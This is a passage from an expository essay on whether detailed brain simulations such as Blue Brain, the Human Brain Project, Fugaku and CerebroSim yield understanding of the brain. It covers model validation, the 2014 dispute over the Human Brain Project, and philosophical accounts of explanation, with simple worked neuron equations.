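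The full model was less stable than the small piece. Of the 60 settings tested in the piece, only the most extreme, a target of 100% of the recorded rates, made the whole network fire in bursts. The researchers ran the full model with targets of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, and the whole network fired in bursts at 30%. They interpret this as a prediction that real tissue cannot sustain higher rates either. They also note that the more active areas already reached 30 to 35% of the recorded rates in the 25% run.

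A less interesting explanation is the artificial input, which the researchers had set on the small piece and carried over unchanged to the full model. Neurons in the full model have on average 45% more synapses from within the model, so some of the input was probably replacing connections that were no longer missing. Retuning the input for the full model would help show which explanation is right.

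The best evidence for the model's activity comes from three published experiments that the team did not use for tuning. In the first, suppressing excitatory cells in layer 4 with light made cells in layers 2 and 3 respond less to a moving whisker, and the same happened in the model. In the second, from the visual cortex, activating a class of inhibitory cells with light changed how strongly neurons responded to patterns of different contrast. The model reproduced the main changes, but none of its cells in a second inhibitory class were reliably sensitive to contrast, whereas some in the real tissue were. The third experiment used brain slices. The team repeated it under conditions closer to a living brain and expected different results, so it is a less useful check.

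### Function

Nobody has shown that the model does anything that a rat's somatosensory cortex does for the rat. A reviewer objected that none of the simulations corresponded to an animal performing a task or feeling a relevant touch. When a mouse explores with its whiskers, certain inhibitory cells in layer 4 filter out signals from the whiskers' own movement, and another reviewer suggested testing whether the simulated cells would do the same. Isbister and colleagues said they would take up the suggestion in a future model of the mouse's whisker region. They wrote that their main aim had been to publish a well-characterised model that others could use, and they described it as a stepping stone towards studying perception and task performance.

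Testing function also requires stating what the tissue is for, and Blue Brain had chosen to build its model without assuming an answer.

### Different circuits with the same activity

Suppose the model had passed every test of its activity. This would still not show that it produces the activity in the way the brain does. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier is enough to see why. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds and an input of 25 mV, it fires about 31 times a second. A neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and an input of 20.83 mV fires at the same rate, because

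20 ln(25/5) = 10 ln(20.83/0.83) ≈ 32 milliseconds

and there are infinitely many other pairs of values that give this interval. An experimenter who knew only the firing rate could not tell the two neurons apart. But they respond quite differently to a change. If the input to each rises by 5 mV, the slower neuron speeds up to about 46 spikes a second and the faster one to about 67. If the input falls by 1 mV, the slower neuron drops to 28 spikes a second and the faster one stops firing, since its input no longer reaches the 20 mV it needs.

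Real circuits have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a three-cell model of the pyloric network, a small group of nerve cells in crustaceans that produces a stomach rhythm by firing bursts in a fixed order. They simulated more than 20 million versions of the model, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable activity.

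Prinz and colleagues also concluded that individual crustaceans may differ considerably in the properties of their cells and synapses and still produce the same rhythm. If so, there may be no single correct set of values for a modeller to find. Building a model from averages over many animals, as Blue Brain did, would also be risky, because the average of two working combinations of values may not work.

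Versions of a model that behave alike under normal conditions can still be compared by disturbing them. In a later study of the same network, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, researchers generated 100 parameter sets with similar output and tested how well each withstood changes. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels.

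Blue Brain's two versions of the wiring offer an example with far more neurons. After Isbister and colleagues rewired the inhibitory cells to match the electron microscope data, they retuned the artificial input until the populations fired at the same target rates as before. But the network now reached those rates differently. In the rewired version, switching on the connections between the neurons made the inhibitory populations fire less than they did when disconnected. The two versions also responded differently to a simulated whisker flick. In the rewired one, excitatory cells in layers 2 and 3 responded much more strongly, those in layers 5 and 6 slightly more weakly, and responses came later in every layer.

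Matching activity in only one condition is therefore weak evidence about mechanism. The evidence gets stronger with each new stimulus or intervention that the model also predicts correctly, but it seldom narrows the candidates to one. The whisker test, for example, still left 21 of 72 combinations of settings.

### Size

Announcements of brain simulations usually lead with the number of neurons, which is a poor measure of any of the four kinds of fidelity. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists early record-size runs. One of them, on a machine from the same IBM family as Blue Brain's first computer, simulated a "mouse-scale" cortex of 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each, or about 50 billion synapses. The mouse cortex simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer in 2025 had only slightly more neurons and about half as many synapses. But it was a much more faithful model, because its neurons had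 branches and it drew on measurements of mouse cells and of the connections between brain regions.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse-scale cortex, Blue Gene/L | 8 million | about 50 billion | Point |
| Cat-scale cortex, IBM supercomputer | 1.6 billion | 0.9 trillion | Point |
| Network on the K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point |
| Human-scale Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point |
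| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point |

In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues described the largest of these in *CerebroSim*. It has about as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, and they ran it on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used magnetic resonance scans to set the number of neurons in each. They used a second kind of scan, which traces bundles of fibres, to estimate how likely neurons in one block are to connect to neurons in another.

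The model has almost no measured detail below the level of the blocks. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and the program draws the strength and delay of each synapse at random from a bell curve. The synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because too little is known about how synapses change across the whole brain to set the parameters. They simulated the brain at rest, with no task, in a normal and an epileptic condition.

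The 100 trillion synapses contain so little information that the program need not store them. To save memory, it can regenerate a neuron's connections from a formula for random numbers whenever the neuron fires, then discard them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this technique and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22% of what it had been. The technique works only because the synapses follow from a short recipe. If they reproduced an actual person's connections, the program would have to store them.

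Feng and colleagues illustrate the model's activity with the spikes of 5,638 of the 86 billion neurons, and describe in words how the two conditions differ. They acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and functional MRI, the usual method of observing activity across the whole human brain, and hope that better models of how neural activity affects blood flow will resolve it. CerebroSim is a major advance in computing, but as a model of the brain it uses point neurons, its wiring is realistic only between regions, its activity does not yet match the scans, and it performs no function that could be tested.

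The Fugaku simulation has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons but models each in far more detail. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of its leaders, told the technology news site GeekWire that every neuron consists of hundreds of compartments, and that the computer needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Even much smaller detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time.

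Its detail is uneven too. The model ran on a program called Neulite. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the neurons have realistic dendrites but a simplified artificial axon, and their main ion channels sit around the cell body. This probably rules out the long calcium spikes in the dendrites that Hay and colleagues worked to reproduce. The program places synapses at random positions on the receiving cell, within general rules about which populations connect. It accepts only a constant current as input, so it cannot feed in a train of spikes from the eyes or whiskers. The Allen Institute describes the simulated cortex as in a resting state. Arkhipov also pointed out that the connections do not change with experience and that the model leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole populations of neurons.

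Arkhipov cautioned that having enough computing power to run a model of a brain does not make the model complete or accurate. He estimated that Fugaku could already hold a similar model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but making that model biologically realistic would take far more experimental data and model building.

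## Building before there is a theory: the Human Brain Project dispute

Arkhipov's estimate for the macaque brain implies that computing power is further along than the data. Markram knew in 2012 that the data on the human brain were incomplete too, but he did not see this as a reason to wait. In his *Scientific American* article that year, he presented the Human Brain Project (HBP) as a plan to build a new scientific instrument, a simulated brain on which researchers would reserve time as they do on the largest telescopes. They would not have to solve the brain's mysteries before building it.

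Critics objected that nobody could measure the connections formed by 100 trillion synapses. Markram replied that his team would instead work from rules of construction, as Blue Brain did. A chart printed with the article showed a complete simulated rodent brain in 2014 and a complete simulated human brain in 2023. Researchers would then be able to switch off a virtual gene or try a drug on a simulated patient.

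Other neuroscientists were hostile before the project had any money. When Markram defended the plan at a meeting in Bern in January 2012, one of them said "It's crap", according to Waldrop's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*. Markram and his critics disagreed mainly about the order of work. He thought a detailed simulation could come first and a theory of the brain would follow from it. His critics thought that without a theory of what the brain does, nobody would know what to put into a simulation or what to learn from it.

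### A billion euros on paper

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the HBP and a project on the carbon material graphene as the winners of its "flagship" competition, each worth up to €1 billion over ten years. The journalist Stefan Theil reported in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) that a jury of 25 picked the two from six finalists. Most of the jurors were not neuroscientists, and the Commission kept their names secret even afterwards. Christoph Ebell, who later became the HBP's executive director, told Theil that the competition began with politicians who wanted European industry to catch up, and that everyone involved had reason to promise more than they could deliver.

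The Commission was to pay only part of the billion euros, about €430 million for the core project, according to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014). The rest depended on scientists across Europe winning grants from national and regional bodies, and on the HBP's managers then accepting them as partners. Much of this money never came. *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (Miryam Naddaf, 2023) reports that the project received €607 million in all, including €406 million from the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert assessment for the Commission, describes the whole €607 million as EU funding. Both figures for the EU's share are far below a billion, but Naddaf's seems more likely because it is close to the €430 million planned in 2014.

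### The revolt of 2014

The HBP started work in October 2013 under a three-person executive committee led by Markram. The following spring, the committee published its plans for the second, larger phase, in which it proposed to drop the subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought. This removed 18 laboratories from the core project. *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* later reported that critics took it as a sign that a collaboration between disciplines was turning into a computer science project.

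On 7 July 2014, neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva organised it. The signatories wrote that the HBP was "not on course" and that many laboratories had refused to join because its approach was too narrow. More than 150 scientists signed at first, and the number soon passed 800. The signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that autumn for their work on how the brain represents an animal's location.

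*Human European Brain Project* (Castano, 2014) reprinted the signatories' demands in full. They wanted a panel of independent scientists, with published names and procedures, to review the project and make binding recommendations on which subprojects should continue and how much money each should receive. Some panel members would then stay on as an outside steering committee. If the Commission could not arrange this, the signatories wanted it to give the money to individual researchers instead. Until the Commission acted, they would not apply for partnering projects. This was a serious threat because the partners were supposed to bring in about half of the budget and much of the data.

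Robert Madelin replied for the Commission eleven days later. He described the HBP's central aim as a "world-class experimental facility" for studying the brain and left the project to define its exact scope.

### Objections to the management and to the science

The open letter contains hardly any argument about simulation. Its signatories complained of narrowness, secrecy and poor management. Scientists who disagree about how to study the brain can share those complaints, which helps explain why so many signed. Individual critics argued, in their own writing and to reporters, against building a simulation before there is a theory.

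The neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent made both kinds of objection in *Nature* that September. Frégnac was taking part in the project at the time, and Laurent had signed the letter. On management, they asked why the Commission had given almost all control of a huge public project to one university and three scientists, two of whom were professors there. They doubted that all the partners had even seen the 180-page draft agreement for the second phase. In their view, the organisers had recruited well-known laboratories to gain credibility and data, and were now pushing them out.

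Their scientific objections fall into two groups. The first concerns missing data. Nobody had a detailed map of the connections within and between brain areas to guide a simulation, and laboratories had no common format for combining results obtained under different conditions. More measurement and better databases could in principle fix these problems, and Markram could reply that his construction rules would fill the gaps in the meantime.

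The other objection would hold even with complete data. Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the planned simulations had no biological hypotheses to test. They accepted that simulation is essential to modern science, but thought it yields understanding only when researchers use it to check a definite idea against experiments and then correct the idea. Without this, they argued, the HBP was becoming "an expensive database-management project".

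In *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* (Nautilus, 2015), the journalist Tim Requarth explains why brain modellers need a hypothesis early. A modeller has to decide what to include. Someone studying a drug may need to represent individual molecules, while someone studying how networks produce thought may need only cells, or something coarser. Weather forecasters can ignore individual air molecules because they know from physics that pressure and temperature capture the combined effect. Neuroscience has no comparable theory of which details can be left out. Edvard Moser told Requarth that anyone who wants to simulate even part of a brain has to start with a hypothesis about how it works.

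Eve Marder, one of the researchers behind the crustacean studies described earlier, went further and told Requarth that modelers should never try to copy the full complexity of a living system, because a model's purpose is to simplify and so reveal general principles. The builders of a complete copy would have to guess many details and end up with something "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

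The roundworm *C. elegans* is some evidence that data alone are not enough. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. Yet almost thirty years later Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute, told Requarth that nobody had a complete model of the worm or understood it. The example is not decisive, because a wiring diagram omits much, such as the strength of each synapse. But it does show that a wiring diagram, the dataset critics most often said was missing, would not have been sufficient.

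Another objection is that Markram's method carefully measures the differences between individual neurons and then averages them away. It therefore avoids one of the hardest questions in the field, which is how a network's activity depends on those differences. *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, a 2021 commentary by a neuroscientist who had been saddened by the plan in 2012, makes this objection while crediting Markram with a deep respect for the richness of biology. It adds that nobody else had a simple answer in 2012 either, and that later American projects with large datasets face the same difficulty.

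### The defenders' answer

The project's official response was conciliatory. Its members were "saddened" by the letter and invited the signatories to a scientific discussion, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. But Markram called the protest a personal crusade, and six leading neuroscientists wrote to *Nature* to express their "dismay" at the leaders' reaction, according to a report archived by News Sniffer.

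Defenders relied heavily on two precedents, the Human Genome Project and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They pointed out that biologists had also attacked the genome project at first and had turned out to be wrong. Richard Frackowiak, a member of the HBP's executive committee, called the project "a CERN for the brain". Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical obstacles, and that physicists at CERN collect new data to test carefully constructed hypotheses.

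The reply about the genome is the stronger of the two. The people who sequenced human DNA knew what a finished sequence would look like and needed no new biology to produce one, but no one can say when a brain simulation is finished without deciding which features of the brain it has to reproduce.

Markram's own argument was better than these comparisons. In the 2012 article he described a cycle in which the builders would put all the available data into the model, run it and compare the results with experiments. They would recheck the data and revise the construction rules if the results disagreed, and otherwise add detail and extend the model to more of the brain. On this view, the rules are hypotheses that every comparison tests. He also named a test for the finished model. Young babies have some grasp of the numbers one, two and three but not of larger ones, so a model of a newborn's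 brain should have the same ability and the same limit.

The test was demanding, but it needed people who study what babies and adults can do. Two years later, the executive committee proposed removing the cognitive neuroscientists from the core project. Frégnac and Laurent's complaint that nothing would correct the simulations was therefore a fairer criticism of the 2014 plan than of Markram's original idea.

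Others replied that the HBP had never been only Markram's project. Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, describes a second group of European laboratories, including his own, that joined from a series of earlier projects. They worked in nearly the opposite order from Blue Brain, first looking for principles in experimental data, then turning these into equations, and then building electronic circuits that followed the equations. Two years before the HBP ended, Destexhe wrote that this line of work had been part of it from the start and remained almost intact.

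The leaders also began to say that the HBP had always been a technology project and that simulation was just a way of organising the world's data. Requarth found this hard to reconcile with the publicity that had sold the project. Their account does fit Madelin's description of a research facility, however, and Frégnac (2023) partly explains it in *Flagship Afterthoughts*. The contract that Markram and EPFL signed with the Commission gave more weight to databases and supercomputers, and less to basic brain research, than the proposal that had won the competition. Frégnac also recalls that most participants never expected a complete digital human brain within ten years.

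### The mediation and the change of leadership

In autumn 2014, the project's board of directors agreed to mediation chaired by Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany. A committee of 27 scientists examined both sides' arguments, and all but two largely agreed with the critics. The committee published its 53-page report on 19 March 2015.

The mediators found that Markram chaired every decision-making, executive and management body in the project and sat on all the advisory boards to which he reported. According to Theil, they also found that he and several other board members had benefited from their own funding decisions. Peter Dayan of University College London, a member of the committee, said he could not remember a project of this size that was so badly run.

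On science, the mediators called the HBP visionary but "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain", as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). They also thought its medical promises were excessive. *Brain Project Needs a Re-Think* (2015), a reprinted *Nature* editorial, describes their alternative. They recommended that the HBP concentrate on software and hardware for handling brain data, and develop these tools with cognitive neuroscientists to solve concrete problems, such as how an animal finds its way or chooses actions to reach a goal. They also recommended that it reverse its decision to exclude monkey research, which would help bridge the gap between mice and humans.

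The mediators judged a detailed simulation premature and wanted it to answer particular questions about behaviour, though they did not say it could never lead to understanding. Most of the HBP's directors still resisted. They told the mediators that the changes would turn a "visionary project into an average one", and that simulation was the project's unique selling point.

The Commission had also arranged its own review, by a panel whose members it did not name. The Human Brain Project (2015) told its funders that the review had been positive, while Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, reported that the panel shared some of the critics' concerns and wanted changes in governance.

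The board had begun to act before either report came out. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) records that it voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee, and a larger board took over. In May the Human Brain Project invited proposals for a new subproject on systems and cognitive neuroscience, with a planned budget of €8.9 million. Research groups, including Markram's, would have to reapply for money every two years. Ebell told Theil that Markram stopped attending internal meetings that year. Scientific leadership later moved from EPFL to Jülich, where the neuroscientist Katrin Amunts became the project's scientific research director.

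### From a simulated brain to shared tools

After 2015, simulating the human brain cell by cell was no longer the HBP's main aim. Its researchers focused less on individual neurons and molecules and more on brain scans and coarse-grained models, which represent a population of neurons by its average activity. Frégnac attributes this to the change of leadership rather than to a new scientific view of the brain. Blue Brain, which had its own Swiss funding, continued to build detailed models of rodent brain tissue and published its first cortex model in 2015.

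In 2016 the HBP opened six online platforms, including ones for simulation, supercomputing and robotics. Amunts told Naddaf that the platforms were "rather independent" at first. During its last three years the project combined them into EBRAINS, an online service where researchers can find brain data, atlases, models and computing time. By 2024 EBRAINS held more than 1,000 datasets and 250 models. Pipa and colleagues report that it had about 8,500 returning users from nearly 1,500 institutions when the HBP ended.

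The best-known part of EBRAINS is the Human Brain Atlas, which Amunts likens to Google Maps. HBP researchers used brains from people who had died to draw three-dimensional maps of around 200 structures, and recorded how these vary from one person to another. They identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They also combined the maps with data on which genes are active where, and linked changes in gene activity in depression to changes in the structure and function of one frontal region. Both discoveries came from mapping and comparison, and neither required simulating a brain.

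The HBP also opened two neuromorphic computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, to outside researchers. Their designers modelled the electronics on networks of neurons, hoping the machines would learn as brains do while using little energy. The computers grew out of the work Destexhe describes, in which researchers began with principles and simplified the biology accordingly. They are an engineering success, but have little to do with the idea of copying a brain in full.

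Simulation continued on a smaller scale. HBP researchers used microscope images to lay out a full-size model of CA1, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Other researchers in the project fitted coarse-grained models to individual patients with epilepsy to help surgeons plan operations. This was the project's most prominent medical application, and it built on software called The Virtual Brain, which dates from 2008, five years before the HBP began.

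The future of these tools was uncertain when the project ended in September 2023. That March, the Commission had turned down a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, though it reopened the competition in June. EBRAINS has survived, and in spring 2026 it was recruiting industry advisers, according to its *Call for Experts*.

### Two verdicts on the result

The HBP did not simulate a whole human brain, but whether it failed depends largely on what one thinks its purpose was.

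The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) is strongly favourable. Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five outside experts, credit the HBP with "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience". They count more than 3,000 publications and 12 spin-off companies, and note that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. But they define the project's specific objective as developing a computing infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, share and model data, which the HBP did achieve. That objective does not include the simulated human brain that Markram had promised for 2023, so the lack of one does not count against the project in their assessment.

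The panel also states that the HBP significantly advanced the understanding of the brain, but its executive summary gives less evidence for this claim. Most of the highlights are atlases, software, machines and medical applications. In one, the panel says that the project's simulations were "revolutionizing our understanding" of brain functions, but it does not name anything that scientists newly understand as a result.

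Scientists who spoke to Naddaf in 2023 applied a different standard. Frégnac called the results "fragmented and mosaic-like" and said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain". Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who had left the project after signing the open letter, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work but saw none. David Hansel, who never belonged to the HBP, thought it had simply set out to understand the brain, without a list of reasonable questions.

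Not every outsider agreed that a project needs such a list. John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, the American counterpart of the HBP, defended gathering data without a hypothesis when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain, and he considered EBRAINS a valuable tool. His argument is a good one for atlases and databases, which researchers with many different theories can use. It is weaker for a detailed simulation, because the builders have to choose which biological processes matter before they start.

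### Bad management or a bad idea

In his retrospective, Frégnac blames a good part of the disappointment on administration. The HBP filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start and planned to spend 7 to 8% of its total budget on administration, as much as on all of theoretical neuroscience. The project was to run for ten years, but its employment contracts were on average shorter than those in ordinary research grants. In France, researchers often had to leave after two years because their employers feared having to make them permanent. The Commission kept changing its reviewers, so nobody judged the work by the same standard throughout. Frégnac was a long-standing critic with a stake in the earlier projects that the HBP absorbed, but the problems he describes would have damaged any large programme and are not evidence against simulation.

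The graphene project, which had the same funder and length as the Human Brain Project, is a rough comparison. By Frégnac's account, it delivered 60 to 70% of the applications it had promised. Its leaders shared decisions more widely, which suggests that management mattered, but they were also developing uses for a material that physicists already understood. We cannot tell from this comparison which difference contributed more to its success.

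Even the HBP's failure to simulate a human brain is weak evidence about whether simulation leads to understanding. It shows that Markram's timetable was wrong and that neither the data nor the computers were ready. But the HBP changed direction about eighteen months after it started, long before anyone could have built the promised model and tried to learn from it. The detailed models of rodent cortex that Blue Brain later finished are a better test.

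Other difficulties come from the method itself, and better management could not have removed them. One arises when researchers fill gaps in the data with predictions, which the HBP promoted as a way around experiments that nobody could perform. Frégnac warns that this produces a mixture of real data, predicted data and data predicted from other predictions. An experiment on a model built from this mixture may reveal something about the model's assumptions but nothing about the brain. Physicists can rely on long chains of prediction because they have strong, well-tested theories, which neuroscience lacks.

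Another problem is how much detail to include, which the critics had raised in 2014. Frégnac writes that after ten years nobody had settled whether simulating spikes is enough, or whether a useful model also needs finer processes within the dendrites or the brain's non-neuronal cells. Coarse-grained models have this problem too. They treat the differences between neurons as random variation around an average, but Frégnac objects that these differences may carry information the brain uses.

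The critics' preferred order, theory before building, did not prevail either. The project's later researchers used simplified models much more and worked more closely with cognitive neuroscientists, but according to Frégnac they still had no theory that connected cells, circuits and the whole brain. He argued that the HBP should have chosen a few hard problems at the outset and formed a team of five to twenty laboratories around each, with a separate group working full-time on theory. His example is a collaboration of 22 laboratories that study how mice make a single kind of decision.

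The HBP's remaining members eventually moved some way towards this view. In a joint 2023 paper, which Frégnac quotes, they distinguish a complete replica of the brain from a model built for a particular purpose, such as planning one patient's operation. They write that the replica is "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use". A purpose gives modellers a reason to keep some details and leave out others, and a way to tell when the model has failed.

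## What an explanation needs beyond a model that runs

Markram saw a clear use for a complete replica of the brain, unlike the Human Brain Project's last members. In 2006 he wrote that a century of research had not settled what the brain's ion channels, receptors, neurons and pathways contribute to its computations. A detailed model, he argued, would give researchers "fine control of any of these elements", so they could change them systematically and see how the whole responded. He also expected the model to show why the brain needs so many kinds of channel and neuron, whereas simplified models use a few uniform ones.

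Having control over the parts is not the same as understanding the whole, and Markram did not spell out how one leads to the other. The argument he needs is roughly this:

1. A faithful model contains every cause of the brain's behaviour.
2. Researchers can inspect and change each part of the model.
3. People can explain whatever they can inspect and change at will.
4. So a faithful model brings an understanding of the brain.

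### Causes and controls

Even a perfect copy of a piece of brain tissue may not contain every cause of what the tissue does. The philosopher Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, illustrates this with a supermarket cash register. An explanation of how it adds up prices has to include the cashier who scans the goods, as well as the machine's electronics and software. The same machine would not add up prices if it were on display in an art gallery. The cortex likewise depends on the rest of the brain, the body and the world, which Blue Brain's cortex models replaced with artificial input.

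Simulations also contain things that the brain does not. Miłkowski notes that modellers usually have to make some decisions without evidence to get the program to run, and that these decisions are notoriously hard to separate from the rest of the model. A defender of simulation can still treat both problems as unfinished work, since a larger model would include more of the surroundings and better data would replace the guesses.

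Researchers can inspect and change every part of a simulation. Miłkowski adds that they can make cleaner changes than in living tissue, and can make some that would be unethical in people. But there are too many possible changes to try them all. Removing the neurons of Blue Brain's last large model one at a time would take 4.2 million runs. Removing them two at a time, to catch cases in which one cell makes up for the loss of another, would take nearly nine trillion. Researchers therefore have to choose which changes to try, and they need some idea of how the system works to choose well.

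### Predicting without running the model

The weakest premise is that people can explain whatever they can inspect and change. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) imagine a circuit model that is accurate down to the ion channels and synaptic vesicles and correctly predicts behaviour. They write that if we could predict the behaviour only by running this model, we would be reluctant to say we understood how the brain produces it.

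Feynman, whose blackboard motto about creating and understanding is popular with people who build brain simulations, also held that we understand a physical theory if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Gao and Ganguli adopt this standard. Physicists understand parts of fluid mechanics in this sense, because they can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without calculating each case numerically. For the brain, Gao and Ganguli want simple coarse-grained models, preferably a series with different amounts of detail, each able to predict some important aspect of behaviour. Comparing the models would show which biological details matter for that behaviour.

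This standard allows the use of computers. Astronomers calculate the future positions of the planets step by step, because there is no general formula for the motion of three or more bodies that attract one another. But they also know, without calculating anything, that a planet closer to the Sun takes less time to orbit it. Gao and Ganguli's objection applies only when people can do nothing with a model except run it.

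Knowing every detail of a neural network does not guarantee understanding how it works. Researchers who trained artificial neural networks in 2015 knew every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and all the training examples. They could do almost any experiment on the networks. Yet they had no meaningful understanding of how the networks worked, and did not even agree on what would count as understanding them.

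A defender of brain simulation could make the weaker claim that full access to a system makes it easier to explain. This is very plausible, but it does not imply that a faithful model brings understanding, because someone still has to find the explanation.

### A population that excites itself

A small example shows what there is to find. Suppose that a group of excitatory neurons is connected mainly to itself, and that a brief stimulus raises its average firing rate by an amount r above the resting level. If the neurons were not connected, this extra activity would die away with a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds. But the neurons keep exciting one another, and this feedback replaces a fraction w of the activity that is lost. In the simplest model,

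τ dr/dt = −r + wr

A computer can step this equation forward in the same way as the equation for a single neuron. Suppose w is 0.98 and r starts at 10 spikes a second. In the first millisecond, 10/20, or 0.5, leaks away and the feedback restores 0.49, so r falls to 9.99. After a thousand steps, or one second, r is about 3.7. A detailed simulation of thousands of branching neurons could show the same slow decline, and a researcher could examine every cell without finding one that sustains its activity on its own for close to a second.

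The equation also has an exact solution:

r(t) = r(0) e^(−(1 − w)t/τ)

The activity therefore fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). If w is 0.98, the time constant is 20/0.02 milliseconds, or one second. If w is 0.99, it is two seconds. The activity lasts much longer than in any single neuron because the feedback almost cancels the leak, leaving only the small difference, 1 − w, to make it fade.

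The simulation shows the activity fading, but the formula shows why it fades slowly and what would change that. A drug that weakened all the synapses within the group by 1% would lower w from 0.98 to 0.9702 and cut the time constant to about 0.67 seconds. Strengthening them by 3% would push w above 1, and the activity would grow until something not included in the equation stopped it. Someone with only two simulation runs, which gave time constants of one second for a w of 0.98 and two seconds for 0.99, might guess three seconds for a w of 1, when in fact the activity would never fade.

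The formula also shows which details do not matter. A group with a few strong synapses and one with many weak synapses behave alike in this model if they have the same w and τ. But a detailed simulation may not list w among its parameters, because w depends on the number of synapses, their strength and how readily the neurons respond. Researchers who had all of these values could still adjust individual synapses for years without noticing that the total feedback matters.

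The formula treats neurons as interchangeable and assumes that they respond in proportion to their input, whereas real neurons differ and have thresholds. A detailed simulation would be a good way to test whether a single number is enough, for example by weakening all the synapses by 1% and timing the result. The formula also takes w as given, so it does not explain how a real circuit could keep w close to 0.98, when an increase of 3% would make the activity run away. Explaining that would require studying how synapses adjust themselves, which brings back some of the detail that the formula left out.

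### Bonini's paradox

The single equation is easy to understand but inaccurate, while a detailed simulation of the same group would be more accurate but much harder to understand. Modellers call this trade-off Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, a professor of business at Stanford. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as puzzling as the system itself.

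Miłkowski concludes that brain modellers should idealize as a matter of principle, deliberately leaving out or distorting parts of the system. Other philosophers had accepted idealization as a practical necessity while computers were too slow and data too scarce. Miłkowski argues that modellers would need to idealize even with unlimited computing power, because a model that is too complex for its users does not explain anything to them.

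The paradox is a weaker objection to simulation than it sounds, because a perfect simulation of a mouse brain would be much easier to experiment on than the mouse, and so probably easier to explain in the end. But it does count against the idea that the simulation itself would be the explanation.

The brain may also have no explanation simpler than the model itself. Some processes appear to be impossible to predict in fewer steps than they take to run, a property the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. If the brain were like this in every respect, no one could do better than run the model. But a system can be unpredictable in detail and still have simple regularities, like those that let weather forecasters ignore individual air molecules.

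The anatomists Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin argue that the brain must be simpler than it looks. In their contribution to DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues' *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* (2016), they estimate that a daily record of every synapse in one human brain over 10,000 days would take up about 10²² bytes. The genetic information from which an embryo builds a whole animal, including its brain, takes up only about 10⁹ bytes. Since an object cannot be more complex than the program and data used to build it, they expect most of the wiring data to be redundant. They recommend looking for the rules by which the cortex builds itself instead of mapping every connection.

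This is a good reason to expect short rules for how the brain develops, but it is weaker evidence about how the adult brain works, because experience also changes synapses and adds information that does not come from the genes. A short recipe for building a network also does not explain what the network does. The formula that generates CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses is short, but nobody could work out from it how normal activity differs from epileptic activity.

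### What different accounts of explanation require

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what counts as an explanation, and a simulation can satisfy some of their main accounts much more easily than others.

#### Mechanisms

The philosopher Carl Craver and others known as mechanists hold that explaining how a system does something means describing the parts, activities and organisation that produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the variables in such an explanation must correspond to features of the real mechanism, and the relations between the variables must correspond to real causal relations. A model that reproduces only the system's inputs and outputs does not meet this standard.

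A detailed brain simulation meets this requirement well, since its neurons and synapses stand for real ones. The self-exciting population also meets it, because w and τ stand for real properties of the group. But the encyclopedia lists other norms that a simulation can fail to meet. A mechanistic explanation should include only relevant factors, describe how the mechanism actually works and not just how it might work, and produce understanding in people with the right background. A simulation that includes everything breaks the relevance norm. Its builders can fix this only by naming the phenomenon they want to explain, because a part is relevant only to a particular phenomenon.

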